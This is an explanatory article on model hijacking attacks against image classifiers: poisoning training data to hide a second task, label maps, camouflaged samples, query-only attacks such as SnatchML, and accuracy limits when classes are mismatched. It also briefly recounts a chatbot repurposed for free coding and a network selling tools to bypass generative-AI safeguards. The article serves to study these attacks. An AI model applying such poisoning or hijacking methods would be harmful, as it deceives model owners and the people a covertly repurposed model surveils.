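# Model hijacking across mismatched classes and data: why it is hard and what it costs the original task

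## What is model hijacking, and what has to match for it to work?

Model hijacking is an attack that makes a machine learning model perform a second task while still doing the task it was built for well enough that its owner doesn't notice. For example, a company might use a model to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and an attacker might want the same model to read handwritten digits. Sorting photographs is the *original task*, and reading digits is the *hijacking task*.

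Salem, Backes and Zhang named and demonstrated the attack in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021). They posted the paper that November and presented it in April 2022 at NDSS, a computer security conference. Later work has broadened the methods considerably, but nearly all of the evidence still comes from small image classifiers, and the attack is easiest to understand by looking at how such a classifier works.

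### From image to predicted class

A classifier takes an input and picks one class from a fixed list. A colour image goes in as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network's layers transform these numbers in turn, and near the end they produce a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called *features*, which describe the image in ways that proved useful during training. Some features may respond to fur or wheels, but most don't match anything so easy to name.

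The final layer turns the features into *logits*, which are raw scores, one for each of the model's n classes. The logits are z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the features of an image x, and W and b are learned during training. The softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), converts the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Some services return only the name of that class. Others return all n scores, which gives an attacker much more information.

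Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the given label. The procedure doesn't check what a label means. "Horse" is just the eighth output. If the training set contains pictures of the digit 7 labelled "horse", training raises the eighth output's probability for them, just as it does for pictures of horses.

### The simplest attack

The simplest hijacking works because a model's computation doesn't depend on what its classes mean. For example, a model might be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The attacker wants it to read the handwritten digits in MNIST, another standard collection.

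The attacker first chooses a *label map*, a rule that assigns an original class to stand for each hijacking class. Salem and colleagues matched the two lists in order, so 0 became "airplane", 1 became "automobile" and 9 became "truck", but any other one-to-one pairing is possible if the attacker uses it consistently. The attacker then relabels the digit images according to the map and gets them into the owner's training data, a step known as *data poisoning*. After the owner trains and deploys the model as usual, the attacker can submit a handwritten 7, receive the answer "horse", and use the map to recover the 7.

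In Salem and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet-18 (a common image network with 18 layers) trained on both collections classified 89.2% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly, half a percentage point less than a *clean* model trained only on the owner's data. It also classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly. An owner who checked only the accuracy on photographs would have little reason to be suspicious.

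The attacker needs to supply a lot of the training data. Salem and colleagues tested a version of the attack that disguises the digits, and found that 10,000 digit images gave the same 99% accuracy on digits as 40,000. But those 10,000 images were still 17% of the training data. Without the disguise, an owner who looked through the data would find a digit in about one of every six files.

### What the attacker can reach

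This attack requires no knowledge of the model, only a way to get examples into its training set. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls that capability *training data control* in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Anyone from whom a model owner collects data may have it. Such an attacker cannot change the model's structure, so the model has the same n outputs before and after the attack, and the hijacking task has to fit into them.

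Supplying data also gives an attacker less power than it seems to when many parties train a model together. In *federated learning*, each participant trains a copy of the model on private data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simulated 50 participants, with five taking part in each of 200 rounds and a single attacker who began poisoning at round 150. The original task was CIFAR-10, and the hijacking task was nine of the ten MNIST digits. The finished ResNet-18 classified about 10% of the digits correctly, no better than guessing, because averaging in the honest participants' updates from later rounds had removed the hijacking. The paper's own method, which alters the digit images but not the model, reached 92.75%.

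An attacker with *model control* sets the model's parameters directly, usually by doing the training. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to gain this control. A company may outsource training to a malicious contractor, or the attacker may train a useful model with a hidden second task and offer it on a public marketplace for others to download and deploy. In either case the owner never sees the attacker's examples, so they need no disguise. Control of training also lets the attacker build components that are not released with the model. In *CAMH*, the attacker keeps a small extra layer and applies it to the logits after each query. The deployed service therefore has to return logits, which the simplest attack does not require.

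An attacker with *query access* can only send inputs to a finished model and read its outputs. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be enough to hijack the model. The attacker runs at least one labelled example of each hijacking class through the model and stores the logits. Each new input then gets the label of the stored example whose logits are closest to its own. Because the attack doesn't change the model, it can't reduce performance on the original task.

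Ghorbel and colleagues also consider attackers who can access the model's inner features, which in practice means someone who runs the model on their own machines, possibly its owner. In one scenario, an operator buys an emotion-recognition model for its security cameras from a trusted vendor, then secretly uses it to track members of minorities. The owner is usually the one deceived, but here the owner deceives the people on camera and whoever approved the system.

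### What hijacking is not

Model hijacking uses methods from older attacks, and the terminology overlaps. Salem and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks that aim to make a model worse at its job, typically by mislabeling some training examples. NIST uses the term for any attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, which includes the simplest form of hijacking. Under the narrower definition, hijacking is nearly the opposite of poisoning, because the attacker needs the model to stay good at its job so that the owner will deploy it.

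A *backdoor* ties a chosen output to a trigger. For example, an attacker might train an image classifier to label any picture with a white square in the corner "airplane". Salem and colleagues treat this as a special case of hijacking in which the second task is trivial, because every input with the trigger gets the same answer. A hijacked model has to learn a harder task, such as telling ten digits apart in handwriting it has never seen, where no single pattern marks the answer.

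*Transfer learning*, an ordinary engineering practice, is closer to hijacking. An engineer takes a network that has already learned useful features, puts a new final layer on top and trains it for a new task. The engineer has permission and a copy of the model, and usually does not care whether the copy still performs the old task, whereas a hijacker lacks permission and has to keep the old task working. The techniques are similar, and Ghorbel and colleagues call their attack "a form of zero-shot transfer learning", meaning transfer with no further training.

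*Adversarial reprogramming*, a related technique that predates the term "model hijacking", makes an unchanged model perform a new task by altering its inputs and reinterpreting its outputs. More recently, *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) used the term "resource hijacking" for a different attack, which induces an AI agent to use its organisation's resources, such as a graphics processor, for an outsider's job.

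### What has to match

Pairing CIFAR-10 with MNIST favors the attacker because both have ten classes and digits are easy to learn. He and colleagues name three ways in which a pair of tasks can be less favorable.

One problem is *class mismatch*, where the hijacking task has more classes than the original task. Suppose the attacker wants the ten-class photo model to recognise the 43 kinds of traffic sign in the German benchmark GTSRB. A label map needs a separate original class for every hijacking class. With only ten available, several signs would have to share a label such as "horse", and an attacker who got "horse" back could not tell which of them the picture showed. The simplest attack therefore needs m ≤ n, where m is the number of hijacking classes and n is the number of original classes. Salem and colleagues state this limit themselves. The reverse case is not a problem, since a model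 with 43 outputs has enough to give each of ten digits its own.

*Data mismatch* concerns the inputs. Part of it is format. MNIST images are grey and 28 pixels square, while CIFAR-10 images are in colour and 32 pixels square. Salem and colleagues removed this difference by enlarging both to 224 pixels and copying the grey values into all three colour channels. Differences in content are harder to remove. A network trained to separate photographs may compute similar features for all digits, which makes hijacking harder for an attacker who cannot retrain it. An attacker who supplies training data also risks detection, because digits stand out among photographs and an owner who looks through the data will find them. For this reason Salem and colleagues developed *camouflaged samples*, which are the attacker's examples altered to look like the original data while keeping the features of their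 own class.

The remaining obstacle is *damage to the original task*. The same weights serve both tasks, so an adjustment that helps with digits may hurt with photographs. An owner who tests a model before release will reject one that does its job badly, so the attacker has to keep the damage small. Adding digits lowered accuracy by half a point. When Salem and colleagues mixed in photographs of faces instead, also undisguised, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 87.7%, two points below the clean model. An attacker who can only query the model avoids this damage but is limited to what the model has already learned.

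### Two accuracies, and a ratio to be careful with

Judging a hijacking takes two measurements. *Original-task accuracy* is the share of the owner's test examples that the hijacked model classifies correctly. Salem and colleagues call it "utility" and compare it with the accuracy of a clean model. *Hijacking accuracy*, called the "attack success rate" in several papers, is the share of the attacker's test examples that the model gets right after the attacker translates its answers back into the hijacking task's labels. A model that ignored the attacker's data would do as well as a clean model on original-task accuracy but no better than chance on hijacking accuracy.

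Chance accuracy depends on the number of classes, m. Random guessing is right half the time with two equally common classes and 1% of the time with a hundred, so a hijacking accuracy means little unless the reader knows m.

He and colleagues report ratios instead. Their *camouflage ratio* is the hijacked model's original-task accuracy divided by that of a clean model. Their *exploitability ratio* is the hijacking accuracy divided by the accuracy of a separate model trained only on the hijacking data. These ratios usefully separate the accuracy lost by sharing a model from the difficulty of the task, but they don't show the absolute accuracy, which can be low on a hard task.

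On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, He and colleagues' clean ResNet-18 is only 61.57% accurate. An exploitability ratio of 60% on CIFAR-100 therefore corresponds to a hijacking accuracy of about 37% (0.60 × 61.57), while the same ratio on MNIST would correspond to about 60%. He and colleagues report exploitability ratios above 85% for most pairs of datasets and above 60% for the hardest, so readers need the clean accuracies to interpret them. An accuracy of 37% is still far above the 1% that guessing would give, but whether it is useful depends on what the attacker wants the answers for.

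The same six public datasets appear in most of this research. The last column of the table gives the accuracy He and colleagues measured for a clean ResNet-18, except for the CelebA figure, which comes from Salem and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits | 10 | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Digits of house numbers, cropped from street photographs | 10 | 95.5% |
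| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 small colour photographs, 600 per class | 100 | 61.6% |
| GTSRB | Over 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs, some kinds far more common than others | 43 | 92.7% |
| CelebA | Over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with 40 yes-or-no attributes | 8, as used here | 80.4% |

CelebA has no natural list of classes for this purpose, so Salem and colleagues made eight by combining three attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling). Researchers also trim the other datasets. Li and colleagues, for instance, kept only the ten most common signs in GTSRB, which makes a much easier hijacking task than using all 43.

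### The harms, and the record so far

Salem and colleagues name two harms, which later papers repeat. The first concerns accountability, because the owner of a hijacked model may be blamed for a service they never meant to offer. Salem and colleagues give the examples of a seemingly harmless public image classifier that secretly recognises faces in pornographic films, and one that sorts people by supposed sexuality from their facial attributes.

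The other harm is *parasitic computing*, in which the attacker runs an application on a model that someone else pays to host. Salem and colleagues quote Google's prices for hosting a model in Europe at the time, from $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, or about $960 to $21,400 for a year of continuous service. For the small classifiers in these experiments, the saving seems small compared with the effort of poisoning someone's training data, and a digit reader will run on any laptop. The risk of blame seems more serious, because an attacker cannot get the same effect by renting a server.

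As of December 2026, no one has publicly documented a deployed model in which an attacker had hidden a second task this way. The evidence comes from researchers' experiments. Ghorbel and colleagues ran theirs on Amazon's commercial cloud, but only against their own models.

The real incidents most similar to model hijacking involve stolen computing. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how developers in 2026 found that the customer-service chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, would also write computer code. One of them worked out how to reach it from outside the company's website, and another connected it to a programming tool. Nobody had trained the chatbot to do anything new. Chipotle soon closed the gap, and a law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed thought the company's costs had hardly changed. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime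 network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a network used customers' credentials to get into hosted AI services and sold tools for bypassing their safeguards. These attackers also gained access to models that could already do what they wanted.

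## How are the attacker's classes assigned to the model's own classes?

The simplest attack pairs the two lists of classes in order. This works because the model learns that pairing when its owner trains it. An attacker who cannot influence training has to find a pairing that suits the already trained model. There are several ways to do this if the hijacking task has no more classes than the original task (m ≤ n).

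### The label map as a function

A one-to-one label map is a function M that assigns each hijacking class k a different original class M(k), such as M(7) = "horse". For m hijacking classes and n original classes, there are n!/(n − m)! such maps, or 3,628,800 for ten digits and ten kinds of photograph.

When m is smaller than n, some original classes have no attacker class assigned to them. An attacker who receives scores can ignore those classes and choose the highest-scoring class among the rest, but one who receives only the predicted class learns nothing when that class is unassigned.

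*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) instead defines the map from the model's original classes to the hijacking classes. The full prediction is h(f(g(x))), where g alters the input x, f is the unchanged model, and h translates the model's output into a hijacking class. This form is more general because h can translate several original classes into the same hijacking class.

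*Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that matched classes by their order in each list, using models trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. ImageNet's list begins with "tench" and "goldfish", so when such a model sorts CIFAR-10 photographs, "tench" stands for airplanes, the first CIFAR-10 class, and "goldfish" for automobiles, the second.

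### Several original classes for one hijacking class

A model with 1,000 outputs has many to spare. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, used the extra outputs when they turned ImageNet models to medical images. They assigned a group Sₖ of original classes to each hijacking class k and averaged the group's probabilities:

score(k) = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ pₛ, summed over the classes s in Sₖ.

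In an example from Tsai and colleagues, the score for autism is the average of the model's probabilities for tench, goldfish and hammerhead shark. On their three medical tasks, they found that assigning a group of the model's classes to each of the attacker's classes gave higher accuracy than assigning a single class. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, also use a group, letting six kinds of fish stand for one kind of skin lesion.

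*Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) uses the highest score in each group of classes instead of the average. The two rules can pick different groups. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.02 and 0.03 in one group and 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17 in another, the second group has the higher average (0.18 against 0.15), but the first has the highest single value.

Neekhara and colleagues found that the input pattern trained faster with the maximum. Once the attack is running, the maximum also requires only the name of the model's top class, whereas averaging requires the scores. The name is enough because the group with the highest maximum is the one that contains the top class.

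Neekhara and colleagues formed the groups by running a blank image through the model, ranking the original classes by score, and assigning them to the hijacking classes in turn. Each hijacking class therefore received a similar share of the classes that the model predicts most readily.

### Pairing classes by how the model already sorts the data

The attacker can also run labelled hijacking images through the model and count its answers. Suppose a model has four classes, and the attacker submits 100 images each of the digits 0, 1 and 2, with these results:

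| | Airplane | Cat | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| Digit 1 | 70 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Digit 2 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The *greedy* rule takes the largest cell, strikes out its row and column, and repeats. The largest cell is 70, so "airplane" stands for 1. The largest remaining cell is 55, so "cat" stands for 0. The larger of the two cells left for 2 is 25, so "ship" stands for 2. With this map, the model classifies 70 + 55 + 25 = 150 of the 300 images correctly before the attacker alters any pixels. Assigning the classes in list order would give 15 + 5 + 25 = 45.

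Li and colleagues tested the greedy rule in HijackFL, their attack on federated learning. The attack leaves the model unchanged and blends a learned pattern into each query. It reserves one original class for another purpose, so a CIFAR-10 model had nine classes available for nine kinds of traffic sign. On a ResNet-18, hijacking accuracy was 75.45% with the greedy rule and 43.85% when classes were matched in list order, compared with about 11% for guessing.

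Greedy mapping did better than list order in most of Li and colleagues' tests. The two did about equally well when a ResNet-18 built for TinyImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, was hijacked to read MNIST digits. Li and colleagues suggest that the model already tended to classify the digits as the first few original classes. With a hundred classes, that would be a surprising coincidence, and the patterns for digits may instead have been easy to learn under either map. In the traffic-sign comparison, list order is just one of 362,880 ways to pair nine classes with nine, so the test doesn't show how a typical map would do.

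The greedy rule doesn't always find the best one-to-one map. Consider another set of counts:

| | Airplane | Cat | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 50 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Digit 1 | 48 | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Digit 2 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 15 |

A greedy assignment takes the 70 and then the 50, which leaves digit 1 with "truck" and gives a total of 140. Assigning "cat" to 0 and "airplane" to 1 instead loses five images on digit 0 but gains 28 on digit 1, for a total of 163. Standard algorithms for the assignment problem always find the highest total and are fast even for large tables.

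A better algorithm for one-to-one mapping can't help when two hijacking classes need the same original class, because only one of them can have it. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, describe an example with CIFAR-10 photographs and an ImageNet model. The best match for "automobile" was "moving van", but the greedy rule had already assigned "moving van" to "truck".

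### Why the map matters more when the model is frozen

When the attacker's examples are in the training data, almost any one-to-one map works. Each row of the final layer's weights W produces the score for one class. If the features φ(x) separate the digits, training can adjust the "horse" row to give 7s a high score as easily as it can adjust the "ship" row. Training can also change the features. The choice of map still matters somewhat, because the "horse" row must also give horses a high score, but matching the classes in list order was enough for Salem and colleagues' near-perfect result on digits.

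The attacker cannot change the weights of a *frozen* model, so the rows of W are fixed. The attacker can change only the inputs and how the outputs are interpreted. With a poor class map, the input pattern therefore has to push images toward classes they don't resemble.

Cai and colleagues measured how the class map affects accuracy in *visual reprogramming*, the usual name for adversarial reprogramming of image models when the aim is ordinary reuse. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained a pattern in a border around each new image. On a collection of cat and dog breeds, accuracy was 9.3% with a random one-to-one map and 62.9% with a map based on counts. ImageNet's own classes include many breeds, so correct pairs were available.

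However, the random map did as well as the counted one on house numbers (SVHN), at 73.5% against 73.1%, and on traffic signs (GTSRB), at 46.1% against 45.5%. This seems at odds with HijackFL's gap of more than 31 points on traffic signs. Training time may explain the difference. Cai and colleagues trained their pattern for 200 passes over the data, whereas Li and colleagues used 100 optimization steps per pattern, so Li's patterns had less chance to make up for a poor map.

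The counts also go out of date. Chen and colleagues counted a frozen model's answers to flower photographs before and after training the input pattern, and found that the best partners for several flowers had changed. Their *iterative* map therefore recounts on every pass, choosing for each hijacking class k

M(k) = the original class s that maximises P(model answers s | image belongs to class k),

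and excluding classes already taken. Compared with counting once, this raised accuracy by 7.9 points on a set of 102 kinds of flower and by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100.

An attacker with no labelled images could pair classes by name. *AutoVP* (2023), a toolkit for visual reprogramming, can do this using the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. It converts the class names into vectors and assigns each new class to the original class whose name has the most similar vector. This suits tasks with related class names, but it would have little basis for matching digits to animals.

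### How much a better map can recover

Even an ideal map has limits. Ye and colleagues compare the error of the best reprogrammed model with E\*, the lowest error that any classifier could reach on the hijacking task. They show that the excess is exactly the smallest value, over the available input changes g, of

[E_any(g) − E\*] + [E_H(g) − E_any(g)].

Here E_any(g) is the error with the best possible map from original class names to hijacking classes, and E_H(g) is the error with the best map of the permitted kind, such as one-to-one. The first bracket measures the information the model has already lost by giving the same answer to images of different hijacking classes. The second is the error added by restricting the map.

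In the second table of counts, the best map of any kind translates each answer into the digit that most often produced it. "Airplane" and "cat" both become 0, "ship" becomes 2 and "truck" becomes 1, which gets 185 images right. The best one-to-one map gets 163 right, so the restriction adds 22 errors. Any map that uses only the class names gets at least 115 images wrong. The 185 correct images are also unevenly spread across the digits, with only 20 of the 100 images of digit 1 translated correctly.

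Ye and colleagues tested the two sources of error on frozen digit classifiers that returned only the predicted digit. The new task was to tell odd digits from even ones in images turned by 90 degrees. When the attacker could choose among four rotations and any mapping of the ten digits to "odd" and "even", 50 examples brought the error on one network down to about 1%. Even with 3,200 examples, the error was still 39.8% when the images were left sideways, and 36.1% when the attacker could rotate them but had to split the digits at a single cut-off. Untrained networks did little or no better than chance even with both freedoms, so the attack relied on something the trained model had already learned.

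### Weighted and learned maps

If the service returns all its scores, the attacker can use every original class as partial evidence. Cai and colleagues write the map as a table of weights ω, with a row for each original class s and a column for each hijacking class k:

score(k) = Σₛ zₛ ωₛₖ.

A one-to-one map is the special case in which each column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Like Cai and colleagues, *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) criticizes such maps because they can miss many-to-many relations between the two sets of classes.

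Cai and colleagues' Bayesian map computes the weights from the counts. Let Nₛₖ be the number of images of class k for which the model predicts s, and Nₛ the total number of images for which it predicts s. The weight ωₛₖ is proportional to Nₛₖ / (Nₛ + λ), scaled so that each column sums to 1. The constant λ, which they set to 1, prevents division by zero. Apart from λ, the fraction estimates the probability that an image belongs to class k given that the model predicts s.

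In the first table of counts, the weights for digit 0 are 0.08 for "airplane", 0.42 for "cat", 0.23 for "ship" and 0.27 for "truck". The greedy map discarded "truck", but here it gets the second-highest weight because the model seldom predicts it and 10 of the 25 images it labeled "truck" were 0s. A variant called BLM+ adds up the model's probabilities for its top few classes instead of counting only the top one.

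A fully learned map treats the weights as a new linear layer and trains them together with the input pattern. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, obtain a linear map without that training. Their method, YORO, passes the labelled images through the model once and records the average logits μₖ for each hijacking class, the share πₖ of images in that class, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the logits vary together within classes. The score for a new image with logits z is

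score(k) = zᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences that are common among images of the same class. A covariance matrix estimated for 1,000 logits can be unreliable, so the method also blends Σ with a simpler matrix that treats the logits as uncorrelated.

The table gives average accuracy on twelve datasets for a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The input pattern is either a border around the image or an overlay.

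| Label map | Border | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Random one-to-one | 27.2% | not reported |
| Counted once, greedy | 37.2% | not reported |
| Iterative | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Bayesian | 45.3% | 49.3% |
| BLM+ | 46.7% | 50.7% |
| Learned linear layer | 56.3% | 60.8% |
| YORO, no pattern training | 68.6% | 69.1% |

The overlay column is the fairer comparison for YORO, because its images in the border tests were a different size from those in the earlier work. With overlays, YORO beat BLM+ by more than 18 points, although the other methods trained their overlays for 200 passes and YORO did not train one. These experiments come from research on reusing models rather than attacking them, but they apply to an attacker who can query a frozen model and see all its scores. They also used models with 1,000 original classes, and a ten-class model would supply far fewer scores to combine.

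YORO's average obscures its weakness on data unlike ImageNet's photographs. With the overlay, it classified 60.6% of house numbers correctly, compared with 79.2% for the Bayesian map with a trained pattern, and it was also less accurate on traffic signs. Training the overlay for 20 passes raised YORO's accuracy on house numbers to 84.7%. The frozen model's scores had not separated the digits well enough for a linear map to classify them, and changing the inputs fixed this.

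## Can a model tell apart more classes than it has outputs?

The label maps described so far need at least as many original classes as hijacking classes. When the hijacking task has more (m > n), a service that returns only its top class lets the attacker distinguish at most n of the m hijacking classes, which caps the hijacking accuracy. If the service returns every score, that cap disappears, although the accuracy may still be poor.

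### The limit when only the class name comes back

Take again the ten-class photo model and the 43 kinds of traffic sign in GTSRB, and suppose the model returns only a name. The attacker can translate ten names into at most ten kinds of sign, and so gets every picture of the other 33 wrong. If all 43 kinds are equally common and the attacker makes no mistakes on the ten, the accuracy is 10/43, or 23.3%. In general, for m equally common classes and m > n,

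hijacking accuracy ≤ n/m.

Sorting the signs into groups doesn't get around this limit. Even if an attacker trains the model to sort the 43 signs into ten groups without error, they still have to guess the sign within each group. In a group of five signs, one guess in five is right, so the group yields as many correct answers as a single kind of sign would. Across all ten groups, 10/43 of the answers are again correct. Altering the picture before sending it doesn't help either, because the model still returns one of ten names.

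The limit is higher when some classes are more common than others, as they are in GTSRB. The attacker can then cover the n most common classes, so the limit is their combined share of the pictures.

Salem and colleagues treat the name of the top class as the model's whole output, so the limit applies to their attack.

### Asking twice

An attacker can get more information by querying the model more than once about the same picture. Two replies from a ten-class model can form 100 pairs, more than enough for 43 signs. In general, q replies from an n-class model can form n^q combinations, so a model with only two outputs would need six queries (2⁶ = 64). The queries have to differ, since sending an identical picture twice normally returns the same answer.

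However, every reply has to be right. If each one is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, two queries give the correct sign 81% of the time and six queries only 53%.

Salem and colleagues proposed a two-query scheme of this kind. The attacker divides the hijacking classes into clusters and gives each cluster its own trigger, such as a coloured square in the corner of the picture. The poisoned training data contain two versions of the attacker's examples. Those without a trigger carry the label of their cluster, and those with a trigger carry their class number modulo n (the remainder after division by n).

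For example, an attacker could number the signs from 0 to 42 and cluster them by tens. To identify a picture of sign 27, the attacker first sends it without a square. The model should answer "bird", class 2 in CIFAR-10 counting from 0, so the sign is between 20 and 29. The attacker then adds the square for that cluster and sends the picture again. The model should now answer "horse", class 7, and the two answers together give 27.

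When Salem and colleagues tried the scheme, hijacking accuracy fell below 30%, compared with about 99% for their ordinary attack. Accuracy on the original task hardly changed. They describe a trade-off between the attack's performance and letting the hijacking task have more classes than the original task.

But the experiment used MNIST as the hijacking task and CIFAR-10 as the original task, and both have ten classes. Taking a digit modulo ten leaves it unchanged, so the second answer alone identifies the digit, and the attacker uses the first only to choose which square to add. The scheme therefore failed on a task for which the model already had enough outputs. If the two steps were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was right at most about 55% of the time (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

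One possible reason is that the training labels conflict. The model has to learn one label for a disguised 7 and a different label for the same picture with a small square in the corner. A version with more distinct triggers might work much better, but we can't tell from this experiment how any version would do on 43 classes.

### What the full list of scores adds

Consider a model with only two outputs, "cat" and "dog". Its two logits are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and every picture lands somewhere on that plane. Suppose the attacker has four classes, A to D, and their typical pictures land at four points on a circle:

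| Hijacking class | Cat logit | Dog logit | Name returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | cat |
| B | 0 | 2 | dog |
| C | −2 | 0 | dog |
| D | 0 | −2 | cat |

With names alone, the attacker can't distinguish A from D or B from C, but the logits separate all four. If a new picture has the logits (−1.5, 0.6), its squared distance from C is (−1.5 + 2)² + 0.6² = 0.61. The squared distances from A, B and D are 12.61, 4.21 and 9.01, so the attacker answers C.

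An attacker gets less information if the service returns probabilities instead of logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the cat logit is 2 higher than the dog logit for both A and D. Both therefore get a cat probability of 88.1%, and an attacker who sees only probabilities can't tell them apart. In general, n probabilities contain only n − 1 independent numbers, because they have to add up to 1. They can still separate more than n classes if the classes produce sufficiently different values.

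Even with logits, classes get harder to tell apart as their number grows. Pictures of the same class don't all land on the same point, and their scatter has to be small compared with the gaps between classes. Four evenly spaced classes on this circle are 2.83 from their neighbours. Forty-three would be only 0.29 apart, so the scatter would have to be about a tenth as large for the attacker to do equally well. A model with more outputs gives the classes more directions to spread out in.

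### Classes that can never win

A weighted label map, like the extra output layer of He and colleagues, computes a weighted sum of the logits for each hijacking class and picks the class with the highest sum. When there are more hijacking classes than logits, the map may be unable to pick some of them, whatever the logits are.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, studied this problem in language models, where each word in the vocabulary is a class. We can draw each class's list of weights as a point. If the point for one class lies inside the shape formed by the points for the others, some other class scores higher on every input. In their example, three classes are at the corners of a triangle, and the model can never predict a fourth class that lies inside it.

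The same thing happens if we add a fifth class E at (0.5, 0.5) to the four above and use each class's coordinates as its weights. For a picture with logits (0.6, 0.8), which is very close to E, the total for E is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. The total for B is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so B wins, and no other choice of logits would give E the highest total.

Choosing the nearest point solves the problem. The squared distance from a picture z to a class point r is |z|² − 2z·r + |r|². The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the highest value of

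z·r − ½|r|².

The second term subtracts a constant from each class's score, and the constant is larger for classes farther from the origin. For the picture at (0.6, 0.8), E scores 0.45 and B scores −0.4, so the picture is assigned to E. A trained layer can do the same by learning a constant for each class. Comparing directions instead of distances also works if no two classes lie in the same direction, because it treats every class as if it lay on the same circle.

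Grivas and colleagues examined seven language models and 143 translation models, and found that only 13 had any unreachable classes, which were rare words and mostly noise. The models' final layers took between 256 and 1,024 features as input, while translation models often have vocabularies of around 30,000 word pieces. Ordinary training can therefore fit many more classes than there are features to distinguish them. However, a ten-class photo model gives an attacker only ten logits rather than several hundred features, so classes are more likely to crowd each other.

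### How SnatchML uses the scores

SnatchML, the attack that needs only query access, uses the nearest-point rule. Ghorbel and colleagues (revised 2025) write ζ(x) for what the attacker reads from the model for an input x, which is either the logits or, if the attacker runs the model, the features.

With one stored example xᵢ\* of each hijacking class i, the prediction for a new input x is

the class i that minimises δ(ζ(xᵢ\*), ζ(x)).

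Here δ is either the ordinary distance or the angle between the two lists of numbers. The rule doesn't limit the number of classes, because the attacker can always store more references. The attacker can also rank people by δ and shortlist, say, the five nearest for someone to check by eye.

In their main test, Ghorbel and colleagues trained models to recognise six emotions in faces and hijacked them to identify which of 85 people a picture showed. They trained the models on CK+, a collection of 593 video clips of people moving from a neutral face to a strong expression. The models had seen the 85 people during training, but not the test pictures. An attacker who received only the name of an emotion could be right at most 6/85, or 7.1%, of the time.

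For a small convolutional network, the paper's table gives an accuracy of 29.8% from logits and 32.9% from features, but its text gives "over 40%". All three figures are well above 7.1%. A model the attacker trained freely on both tasks reached 98%.

They also tested the emotion models on Olivetti, a collection of 400 photographs of 40 people who were not in the training data. The same small network reached 31.9% from logits and 56.4% from features, although the text again gives a higher figure, over 60%. MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, reached less than 8% either way, so the result depends heavily on the model.

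The small network was nearly 100% accurate on two further collections, one of nine celebrities and one of 47 computer-generated people. These were probably easy tests. For the celebrities, Ghorbel and colleagues used an image generator to add expressions to neutral photographs, so a query and its reference could be versions of the same picture.

Using a model's scores doesn't always let an attacker beat the accuracy limit for using only the names of its predicted classes. Ghorbel and colleagues used UTKFace, a collection of 20,000 faces, to hijack two-output gender classifiers to predict which of five ethnic groups a person belonged to. If the groups were equally common, a perfect attack using names would be right 40% of the time. The attack using logits was right between 26.6% and 30.3% of the time across four kinds of network, compared with 20% for guessing. The two logits of a gender model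 seem to contain little information about ethnicity, which limits what an attacker can recover by comparing distances.

Comparing distances, as SnatchML does, can also miss information in the values a model produces. In the CK+ test, Ghorbel and colleagues trained a separate neural network to identify people from the values the small emotion model produced. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 29% for SnatchML. The separate network needs enough labelled pictures to train on, whereas SnatchML can run with one per class.

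### As the hijacking task gets larger

Ghorbel and colleagues measured accuracy for 36 combinations of n outputs and m hijacking classes, with n from 2 to 10 and m equal to 4, 8, 20 or 40. Accuracy fell as m/n grew, but it still reached 80% in some cases where m = 5n, although the predicted labels alone would allow at most 20%. Only two of the combinations had m = 5n (4 outputs with 20 classes and 8 outputs with 40), so this result is weak evidence of the usual accuracy at that ratio.

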